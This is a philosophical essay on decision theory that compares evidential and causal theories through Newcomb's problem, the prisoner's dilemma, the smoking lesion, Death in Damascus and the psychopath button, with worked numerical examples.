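U(two-boxing) = (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

These are the same values as in the table with full and empty. The coin is still a problem, because its cells contain evidential averages however we weight the columns. Joyce removes these averages by using causal supposition inside the cells too. He does this with imaging, an operation Lewis described in 1976. To image on an option, the agent moves its credence in each world where it does something else to the most similar world where it takes that option.

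For an agent that is undecided between one box and two, imaging on one-boxing works like this:

| World | Credence before choosing | Given one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing removes the two-boxing worlds and scales up the credences of the rest. Imaging keeps the contents of the box as they were and changes only the act. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Imaged credences are still probabilities, so the proof of partition invariance works with them in place of Cr(w | A). Both columns of the coin table now favour two-boxing by $1,000.

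*Confession of a causal decision theorist* groups EDT and the main versions of CDT as "suppositional" theories, which differ in how they suppose that the agent acts. Joyce thinks the two sides disagree only about this. If so, partition invariance can't settle Newcomb's problem, because a partition-invariant theory can recommend either choice.

The drawback of imaging is that its results depend on which worlds count as similar. We assumed that the world most similar to "two boxes, empty" is "one box, empty", where the contents are the same. Someone could instead pick "one box, full", where the predictor is still right. Imaging on one-boxing would then give a full box a credence of 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99, and one-boxing would be worth $990,000, as in EDT. Imaging therefore replaces the problem of choosing states with the problem of choosing which worlds are similar.

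A causal decision theorist will answer that similarity has to follow causation, and that the contents of the box don't depend on the choice. Joyce accepts that this makes beliefs about causes a basic part of the theory. He thinks they can't be explained with ordinary conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey had hoped. One participant in the LessWrong discussion calls the difference between choosing a partition and defining the conditionals cosmetic. This is partly right, since the causal assumptions have to enter somewhere, but an agent that has built them into its conditionals can use any convenient table without checking it for richness.

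### Dividing the options

We can also divide an option into more specific versions of itself. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a coarse option is the average value of its finer versions, weighted by the agent's credence that it will carry out the option in each way:

V(A) = Σ Cr(Aᵢ | A) × V(Aᵢ)

This follows from the earlier proof if the "states" are different ways of doing A. Suppose someone is deciding whether to cycle to work or take the bus. The bus is worth 5, cycling along the canal is worth 10, and cycling along the main road −10. She thinks that if she cycles, there is a 70% chance she will take the canal. Cycling is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so she takes the bus.

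If the agent lists the two cycling routes separately, cycling along the canal has by far the highest value. The bus is still worth 5 and cycling, with the route left open, is still worth 4, but the longer list includes an option that the shorter one left out. Partition invariance guarantees that each option keeps its value, but the agent may still fail to list the right options.

Listing options in more detail never lowers the value of the best one. Under Jeffrey's Averaging axiom, if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is never better than both or worse than both. The best way of cycling is therefore at least as good as cycling in general. If the cyclist can choose her route, she should list the routes and ignore the 70%, which is only a prediction of her own choice.

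CDT faces the same issue. To evaluate "cycle", a causal decision theorist has to say which route the agent would take if she cycled. But perhaps she isn't free to choose the route. If the canal path is often closed and she won't know until she gets there, "cycle along the canal" is not an option she can choose before leaving home, and 4 is the right value for setting off by bike.

### Professor Procrastinate

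It's harder to say what an agent can choose when the obstacle is its own later behaviour. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the standard example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The professor is the best person for the job and has time to do it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing prevents him. That would be worse than declining, because if he declined, the editor would find another reviewer.

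Let a review by the professor be worth 10, a review by somebody else 6, and no review 0. If his options are "accept" and "decline", he should decline, because accepting would lead to no review. If his options are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", the best one is "accept and write", which requires him to accept.

Actualists judge an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, so they think he should decline. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, also thought he ought to accept and write the review. In their view, it can be true that someone ought to do two things together but not that he ought to do the first of them. Possibilists look at the best course of action open to the agent over time, and they think he should accept because accepting is part of that course.

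Actualism seems to let the professor use his own laziness as an excuse. Possibilism implies that he should agree to review the book, even though he can predict that it will then go unreviewed, which seems worse than if he had declined.

Brian Hedden proposes treating options as decisions that the agent can make now. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on CDT endorses his point that decisions should be compared with rival decisions, and gives the example of a driver facing a flooded road. Driving through would save time, but a decision to drive through might end with the car stuck in deep water. The value of a decision therefore depends both on how good the act would be and on how likely the agent is to carry it out.

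Suppose the professor thinks that if he decides now to accept and write the review, there is a 10% chance he will write it. That decision is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and deciding to decline is worth 6. He should decline unless he can raise the chance above 60%, perhaps by promising a colleague a large sum if he misses the deadline. If he can do that today, accepting and making the promise is another option he should consider.

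The best way to decide how finely to divide options seems to be to count only what the agent can settle now. The professor can't settle today that he will both accept and write the review, so "accept and write" isn't one of his options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view that maximising utility applies only to options the agent can adopt immediately and at will, and that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is. On that view, the professor may be right to decline today, though he would still be wrong to put off the review if he had accepted.

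Decisions can themselves be coarse or fine. The cyclist can decide to cycle and leave the route for later, or decide now to take the canal path. These decisions may have different values, so she should consider both. Hedden's proposal also still lets the professor use his expected procrastination as an excuse to decline. It explains why declining makes sense today, but it doesn't make the procrastination any more reasonable.

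### Whether to look for finer options

An agent often doesn't know what the finer versions of its options are. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model an agent that can stop to think before acting. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits both.

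In the simplest version of the model, an agent takes the option A that currently looks best and divides it into two finer acts. Before it has done the thinking, it doesn't know what their values u₁ and u₂ will be, or the probability q that doing A would mean doing the first of them. It has credences about all three. London and Mohseni assume that

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where E is the average over everything the agent thinks it might discover. They call this the refinement reflection principle. It means that the agent doesn't expect further thought to make A look better or worse on average. An agent that did expect this should already have changed its valuation. They also assume that the agent gives some credence to u₁ and u₂ being different, and that both finer acts have a positive probability.

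These assumptions imply that free refinement has a positive expected value. An agent that hasn't refined A can expect the weighted average of the two versions' values, while one that has can choose the better version, which is worth more than the average unless the two are equally good. For example, suppose the agent expects to find one version worth 8 and another worth 2, but doesn't yet know which is which. If it would be equally likely to carry out either, A is worth 5 before refinement. After refining A, the agent can choose the version worth 8, so it gains 3.

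If the thinking needed for each refinement lowers the agent's payoff, the agent should stop when the next refinement's expected gain is smaller than that loss, assuming that the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a loss of 1 each time, it should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The same approach can help an agent that doesn't know how to weigh its values against each other. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than staying silent. She can then choose it without deciding how much honesty is worth in terms of compassion. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's credences allow for such an option, but this result doesn't show that it happens often.

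How far the main theorem applies to a real agent depends on whether the agent satisfies the reflection principle and on what it can control. The principle is demanding. People who know that their plans tend to look worse on closer inspection, but haven't lowered their valuations accordingly, don't satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that an agent can choose either of two versions of an act once it has distinguished them. London and Mohseni do allow for a limit to how precisely an agent can control its acts, even if it can imagine finer distinctions. That limit matters a great deal for Professor Procrastinate. He can divide "accept" into versions worth 10 and 0, but noticing the better one doesn't make him any more likely to write the review.

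## Newcomb's problem told in different ways

So far the decision table has changed while the boxes, the money and the predictor have stayed the same. Philosophers also change the story, replacing the predictor with a fellow prisoner, a copy of the agent or a gene, and claim that the agent still faces Newcomb's problem. This is plausible only if the payoffs keep the same pattern and the agent's choice is still evidence about something the choice can't affect.

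### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) uses a version in which each serves nine years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

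Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaces the years with money. Each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box. If he leaves it there, he gets no reward himself, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's winnings are then:

| | Other prisoner leaves his $1,000 | Other prisoner takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
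| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already noticed this and called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of the problem. Lewis wanted to show that the resemblance goes beyond the payoffs, because the other prisoner can fill the predictor's role. In both stories, the agent can take $1,000 and may also receive a million, but nothing it does now affects whether it gets the million. The stories differ only in whether the million depends on a prediction or on the other prisoner's choice. Lewis removes this difference in four steps.

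1. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice. Filling the box in advance is a vivid way to ensure that the agent can't affect its contents, but a later prediction would do just as well if the agent couldn't affect that either.
2. Nobody has to predict anything. It is enough that the million depends on a process whose result could support a prediction, even if a machine pays out and nobody thinks about what the result means.
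3. Simulation is such a process. Someone could put a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation and see what it does. The replica might be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer.
4. The replica can be a poor one. Another person facing the same choice is already a replica of sorts, so the other prisoner will do.

How poor can it be? Let a be the agent's credence that the other prisoner takes his money, given that the agent does, and b its credence that the other leaves his, given that the agent does. By Jeffrey's formula,

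V(leave) = b × $1,000,000

V(take) = (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Leaving the money has the higher value if a + b is more than 1.001, which means the average of a and b must exceed 0.5005. The predictor in Newcomb's problem had to pass the same threshold, and two strangers who think only slightly alike could pass it. Below it, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the money.

Lewis concludes that people who take one box and people who cooperate with a like-minded partner hold "one opinion in two guises". He rejects that opinion in both forms, and would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were. He also argues that some philosophers are wrong to dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach us anything, because it is equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma, which is common in real life.

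### Bermúdez's objection

In 2013 Bermúdez, the philosopher who defends some framing effects, argued that the equivalence removes what makes the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma. As Badici reconstructs the argument, one prisoner's choice can stand in for a prediction of the other's only if the two are similar enough to simulate each other and know that they are. Prisoners who know this can rule out the outcomes in which one takes the money and the other leaves it. They then have no temptation to exploit a cooperative partner and no fear of being exploited.

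Badici replies that Lewis's argument does not require so much confidence. If a and b are both 0.51, the agent thinks there is a 49% chance that the prisoners will choose differently, so all four outcomes are still possible. An agent who follows EDT still values leaving the money at $510,000 and taking it at only $491,000. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also sides with Lewis. The reply seems right to me about strangers, though Bermúdez still has a point about perfect copies.

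Bermúdez later added that a prisoner makes a strategic choice, which depends on what another agent chooses, while someone facing Newcomb's boxes makes a parametric choice, against a fixed background. Badici thinks Newcomb's problem involves enough game theory that two such problems side by side count as a strategic game. It is also hard to see why the distinction should matter to a single prisoner who already has credences about the other. In both EDT's and CDT's formulas, the other prisoner's motives matter only as evidence about what he will do.

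Jordan Howard Sobel raised a different worry in 1985. Suppose a prisoner is 99% sure that he will take the money and 99% sure that the other prisoner will too, but for unrelated reasons. The two are about 98% likely to act alike. But if he leaves his money, the other is still 99% likely to take his own, so leaving it has an expected value of $10,000 and taking it $11,000. In Lewis's terms, the average of a and b is exactly 0.5, and EDT and CDT agree that he should take the money. Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, because a good replica has to reason like the agent, and these prisoners merely expect to make the same choice.

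Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas, namely those in which the predictor, like the agent, would prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, recommends taking both boxes if the agent plays once and one box if the game is repeated indefinitely.

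### Playing against a twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Nozick described in 1969, the agent plays against a copy, or near copy, of itself. If the players are two runs of one deterministic program with identical inputs, they will make the same choice. Each gets a million if both leave the money and a thousand if both take it.

CDT still recommends taking the $1,000, because the agent ends up with that much more whatever the twin does. Critics object that this compares outcomes that can't occur, since the twins can't choose differently. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie says he "quasi-causes" the double's throw by throwing his own stone. This isn't real causation, but he thinks it is just as good for making sure that something gets done. He draws on Lewis's paper for some of his points but reaches the opposite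 conclusion.

A defender of CDT can answer that a deterministic program has only one possible output, so comparing two options under any theory means supposing something that won't happen. But EDT requires supposing that the output was different in both runs, while CDT requires supposing that it was different in only one, even though the runs are identical. CDT's supposition seems to me harder to defend, which is why the twin case is a stronger argument against CDT than a prisoner's dilemma between strangers.

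### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is pleasant and doesn't cause cancer. A genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people. Most people think that someone who would enjoy smoking shouldn't give it up just because smoking is evidence of the lesion. If EDT implies that she should give it up, that counts against EDT.

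| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | $1,000 for certain, perhaps $1,000,000 | The same | A small pleasure for certain, perhaps a long life |
| Correlation | High in most versions | Perfect for exact copies | Usually moderate |
| Causal direction | The agent's makeup affects the prediction and the choice | A shared design affects both choices | The lesion affects the choice and causes cancer |
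| Source of the correlation | The predictor's skill | The same procedure running twice | A craving, or some other effect of the lesion |

The agent's choice has no effect on the prediction, the twin or the lesion. The important difference is that reasoning differently all along might have led to a different prediction but would not have removed the lesion.

### Does the story leave something out?

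Some philosophers think one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because the problem doesn't give enough information. In 1975 Isaac Levi argued that a high overall accuracy doesn't settle how often the predictor is right about one-boxers, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution without the missing probabilities. Neal supplies them by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

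David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that the story fits two different games. In one, the predictor is accurate given either choice. In the other, the prediction and the choice are probabilistically independent. If the box is full with probability p in the second game, the predictor is right about a proportion p of one-boxers and 1 − p of two-boxers, which always averages 0.5. That is below Lewis's threshold, so even an agent following EDT takes both boxes. If one-boxers have the first game in mind and two-boxers have the second, they aren't really disagreeing.

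Neal objects that the second game drops the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. But two-boxers can accept the first game in full and don't need the second, since causal decision theory (CDT) gives no weight to the evidence their choice provides.

The timing of the choice can also be redescribed. Wolfgang Spohn suggested in 2011 that participants have in effect decided before the prediction, even if they haven't considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view they already held. On this description, deciding to take one box could help cause the million to be in the box. Neal replies that people sometimes reconsider a view and end up with a quite different one, and this is hard to deny.

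### Two attempts at a full description

Bermúdez challenged defenders of Newcomb's problem to describe a case completely and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal responds by describing a predictor that sorts people into categories by characteristics such as education, height and brain volume, and has data on how often people in each category take one box.

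In one of his examples, people fall into two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box, and the smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It therefore correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Collecting the data would require some deception, since the first participants have to believe in an accuracy the predictor hasn't yet achieved, but nothing supernatural.

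Under EDT, a participant who doesn't know her category should value one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000. Neal hopes that seeing how the prediction works will convince everyone to take both boxes anyway, because the participant's category and the contents of the box are already settled. But a one-boxer can agree with every detail and still point out that 77% of people who take one box find a million dollars in it. The full description shows that the conflict between EDT and CDT is real, but doesn't resolve it.

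Neal gives different advice if the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would have experiences like hers. She then can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks these equally likely and wants the real participant to be rich either way. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If she is the participant, taking both gains $1,000. CDT now favours one box by

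0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This depends on what the simulation wants. If it will get nothing and cares only about its own winnings, two-boxing is better by $500. This kind of uncertainty also doesn't make selfish twins cooperate under CDT, because each gains $1,000 by taking the money, whichever twin it is. Neal treats the prisoner's dilemma as closer to a simpler, impersonal version of Newcomb's problem and recommends not cooperating.

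Sjölander fixes the description with structural equations, which state what causally determines each variable. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects two-boxing and 0 otherwise. The agent's winnings are

U = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

The equation for the prediction, Y, includes the agent's decision theory, because that theory might leave traces in the agent's eye movements or brain activity for the predictor to detect. The agent's choice, A, is not in the equation, so it has no effect on the prediction.

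Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should spread through the population. He assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box. Δ is how much more likely a prediction of two-boxing becomes if people follow CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and people get $1,000 more under CDT. If Δ is just one percentage point, they average $9,000 more under EDT.

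In the smoking lesion problem, following a different theory doesn't change who has the lesion, so CDT does at least as well as EDT. Sjölander's measure therefore separates this problem from Newcomb's, though many writers treat the two as alike. But it rates how well an agent does if taught a theory before the prediction is made, so a two-boxer can accept the result, just as she can accept that a habit of one-boxing is worth acquiring early.

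### What the agent knows about its motives

EDT may not require people to give up smoking after all. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), someone who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 people have the lesion. The lesion gives 90% of them a craving to smoke, and only 10% of the others have that craving. Of those with the craving, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Of those without the craving, 20% smoke.

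| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 360 | 40 |
| Craving, doesn't smoke | 90 | 10 |
| No craving, smokes | 10 | 90 |
| No craving, doesn't smoke | 40 | 360 |

Overall, 74% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers have the lesion. Suppose smoking is worth 1, avoiding cancer is worth 1,000, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer while nobody else does. Under EDT, an agent who knows only these overall rates should value smoking at 0.26 × 1,000 + 1 = 261 and not smoking at 0.74 × 1,000 = 740.

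Now suppose she notices that she has a craving. Among people with a craving, 90% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth 101 and not smoking 100, so she should smoke according to EDT as well as CDT. If she notices that she has no craving, the values are 901 and 900. As Neal notes, Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly chosen person from beliefs about the person deciding, and only the second kind should guide her choice.

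The defence requires the agent to know her own motives and the lesion to work only through them. If the lesion changed her desires without her noticing, smoking would still be evidence that she had it. Sjölander's equations support a related point. If everyone followed EDT or CDT, and the lesion affected neither their theory nor their beliefs, it couldn't affect whether they smoked, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated.

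Noticing an inclination could also lead EDT to take both boxes if the predictor had detected only that inclination. But Newcomb's predictor is supposed to anticipate the agent's final choice, after any second thoughts. Suppose 1,000 people notice an inclination to take one box, and 200 of them change their minds. If the predictor is right about 99% of those who changed their minds and 99% of those who didn't, each person's final choice is still strong evidence about what is in the box. To remove that evidence, a participant would need to know nearly everything the predictor used.

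In Neal's example with two categories, a participant may know how the predictor treats each category and learn which one she is in. If she is in the smaller category, she knows the box is full. If she is in the larger one, the box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does. Under EDT she takes both boxes in either case. Another participant might face the same predictor without knowing her category, perhaps because it depends on her genes, and under EDT she would take only one box. Only the second participant faces Newcomb's problem, so a description of the boxes and the predictor is incomplete unless it includes what the agent knows about itself.

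Deciding to randomise can have the same effect. Neal imagines that half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell these groups apart, so it is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full, whatever the result of her random draw.

Experimenters can't easily tell which problem their participants think they face. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Arif Ahmed suggested that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations, in which case taking both boxes would have been the right choice under EDT. Neal sees little reason to think the participants believed this. He also points out that the program didn't exist and that only about a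 dollar was at stake.

### A predictor that knows the agent better than it knows itself

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, expresses this dependence on self-knowledge as a formula. He separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The believing part has credence p that the deciding part will take one box. The predictor has the same prior credences and all the agent's data, plus some of its own, which gives it a credence ω that the agent will take one box. It fills the opaque box with probability ω.

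The agent doesn't know ω, but the values it considers possible must average p. Let σ² be their variance. For any given ω, the chance that the agent takes one box and finds it full is ω × ω, which averages p² + σ². Dividing by p gives

Cr(full | one-boxing) = p + σ²/p

and similar reasoning gives

Cr(full | two-boxing) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing is therefore at least as good by these conditional credences exactly when

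$1,000 / $1,000,000 ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the share of its uncertainty about its own choice that the agent expects the predictor's extra data to remove. This share is 0 if the predictor knows nothing more than the agent does, in which case two-boxing is better, and 1 if the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do.

For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the agent thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The box is then 82% likely to be full if the agent takes one box and 18% likely if it takes both, so one-boxing is worth $820,000 and two-boxing is worth $181,000. One-boxing is still slightly better when the predictor's advantage is much smaller, with ω equally likely to be 0.516 or 0.484. In that case, the box is about 50.05% likely to be full if the agent takes one box, which is Lewis's threshold again.

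Hoang calls these expectations counterfactual, but they use the conditional credences of EDT. A causal decision theorist can accept the theorem and still take both boxes, since the predictor collected its extra data before she chose. The theorem does explain how two followers of EDT can face the same predictor and choose differently, because one knows more about herself. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is already certain what it will do.

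## Options whose value changes when the agent predicts its own choice

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ranks the options the same way whatever it expects to choose, but with other payoffs its expectation can reverse the ranking. "Go to Aleppo" can be the best option by the causal formula while "go to Aleppo, as I am about to do" is the worst. The second description adds evidence to the first, so description invariance allows the two to have different values. These cases are awkward because the agent gets the new evidence from its own deliberation.

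### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book based on reliable predictions made weeks ago, and the man will die only if the book names the city he is in tomorrow.

Suppose that survival is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the book is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses. Let q be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, so

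U(Aleppo) = 100 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.8q) = 90 − 80q

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 10 + 80q

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 74 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 |

Each city looks worse to him as he becomes more confident of being there. If he follows causal decision theory, he should leave when he is sure he will stay, but stay once he is sure he will leave.

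EDT avoids this because it never uses q. His chance of surviving is 10% given either choice, so both are worth 10. According to the LessWrong page *Death in Damascus*, an EDT agent will do whatever makes its last days more comfortable, which presumably means avoiding the camel ride. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use problems of this kind to argue for functional decision theory (FDT), which chooses the output of the agent's decision function.

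### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan offered several such cases as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the best known, pressing a button will kill all psychopaths. The agent would like that, unless he is one himself. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives pressing a value of 10 if the agent isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, while doing nothing is worth 0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the agent is certain that he is a psychopath if he presses and certain that he isn't if he doesn't. His credence that he is a psychopath then equals q, his credence that he will press:

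U(press) = 10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q

If q is 0.02, pressing is worth 8 and CDT recommends it. But given that he presses, pressing is worth −90. Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational, because nobody should choose an option they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) replies that Egan combines advice from one moment with beliefs from another. Under CDT, pressing is the better option only while the agent doubts that he will press. Once he expects to press, refraining is better. Armendt makes this point about another of Egan's examples, in which a brain lesion makes people both attempt murder and miss. He adds that the intuition against shooting comes from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no reason, when one more step would make shooting look good again.

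Schwarz doubts that a rational agent could start out confident that he isn't a psychopath, as Egan's case requires. If pressing were rational and the agent knew that he was rational, he would expect to press, and then he couldn't have that confidence. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection also fails if one view of what counts as an option is combined with a popular account of intentions.

These replies clear CDT of giving one piece of bad advice, but they leave it giving advice that keeps changing.

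### Ratifiable options

Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a remedy in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). To test an option, the agent supposes that it has decided on that option, then compares how well it would do by carrying out each available option. The option is ratifiable if it still looks best. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept, like those in game theory.

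In Newcomb's problem, an agent that supposes it has settled on one box should be 99% confident that the opaque box is full. Taking one box would then be worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If the agent instead supposes it has settled on both boxes, taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because if the man has settled on one, that city is worth 10 and the other is worth 90. The button has no ratifiable option either, since refraining is better by 90 if the agent will press, and pressing is better by 10 if he will refrain. A rule that allows only ratifiable options therefore rules out every option in the cases where CDT most needs fixing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes attempts to fix EDT by letting it reconsider its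 decisions as largely unsuccessful too.

Harper suggested in 1986 that the man toss a coin. If Death can't predict how the coin will land, the book has an even chance of naming the right city. If the man has settled on the coin, then the coin and each city are all worth 50, so the coin is ratifiable. Randomising is less clearly helpful with the button, since perhaps only a psychopath would build a device that presses it one time in ten.

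Paul Weirich had already described a case in which Death punishes coin-tossers by finding them wherever they go. Armendt thinks such penalties are rather artificial, but also warns against solving a decision problem by adding an option to it.

### Letting deliberation run

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent evaluates its options, treats the result as evidence about what it will do, updates its other beliefs to match, and evaluates the options again. He said that a rule for these updates "seeks the good" if it raises an option's probability only when that option looks better than what the agent currently expects to get.

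With two options, a simple rule of this kind is

new q = q + [U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus)] / 100

where q can't go below 0 or above 1. If the man starts out 20% confident that he will go to Aleppo, his deliberation runs as follows:

| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 35.6 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
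| 3 | 0.565 | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 53.1 | 46.9 |

He changes his mind at every step, but each swing is smaller than the last and q approaches 0.5. At that point, both cities are worth 50, so he has no reason to change q further and is at an equilibrium. If the camel reduces the value of one option by 8 units, the equilibrium moves to 0.45, where both options are worth 46.

Under the same rule, q for the agent with the button rises from 0.02 to 0.1 in one step, and pressing is then worth 0, the same as doing nothing. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has the higher value at every step, so the agent becomes certain that it will take both.

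Whether the man in Damascus settles depends on the step size. If we divide by 50 instead of 100, he goes from 0.2 to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and keeps alternating. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always converges in this problem, while adjustment in discrete steps may need some damping.

### Does the agent have to reach equilibrium?

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks a rational agent must always be in equilibrium. He regards the step-by-step model only as a way of showing that an equilibrium exists, since an ideally rational agent would never have started with the wrong credences. On this view, the man in Damascus should have a credence of 0.5 that he will go to Aleppo.

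Joyce reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. He argues that an agent should use any freely available information relevant to its decision before it acts. In an unstable problem, each round of deliberation supplies more of this information, so the agent should keep deliberating until it reaches equilibrium. It can then pick either of the tied options.

Armendt accepts that persistent deliberation leads to equilibrium but denies that CDT requires an agent to deliberate that long. Deliberation takes time, and an agent that has to stop early should do what looks best then. He advises agents to recognise an unstable problem after a step or two and "just pick", without calculating the equilibrium.

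All three views permit pressing the button in some circumstances, so none of them supports Egan's claim that refraining is the only rational choice. Joyce suggests that loss aversion may explain the intuition that the agent should refrain, and Solomon appeals to risk aversion in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. At equilibrium, pressing is a gamble with a 10% chance of −90, and many people would refuse it even though its expected value is 0. But the problem is still unstable if we build this reluctance into the agent's values. For example, counting the loss double moves the equilibrium from 0.1 to about 0.05.

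The options also have to stay tied once the agent predicts how it will break the tie. If the man knows that he always picks the first city in alphabetical order, he can predict that he will go to Aleppo, and Damascus becomes the better option. So "just pick" works best for agents that can't foresee what they will pick, which rules out a program that can read its own tie-breaking rule.

### Ahmed's objections

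Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that a causal decision theorist must endorse pressing the button. Call the original button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence of being a psychopath. If the agent can either press B or do nothing, he should press B. If he has to press A or B, A is better by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath, so CDT favours A. Ahmed concludes that pressing A must be better than doing nothing.

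Schwarz answers that button A doesn't have the same value in both problems. If an agent who follows CDT must press A or B, he expects to press A and so expects to be a psychopath, which makes A worth −90. With a fee of 1, B is worth −91. If his only options are pressing A and doing nothing, he ends up 90% confident that he isn't a psychopath, and A is worth 0. Offered all three options, he should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A.

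This reply works, but a causal decision theorist who gives it has to accept that an option has no value until we know what else is on offer. Sen's guest could explain why taking a slice of cake meant something different when there was a bigger slice on the plate. Here the physical act and its effects are the same, and only the agent's opinion of himself has changed with the list of options.

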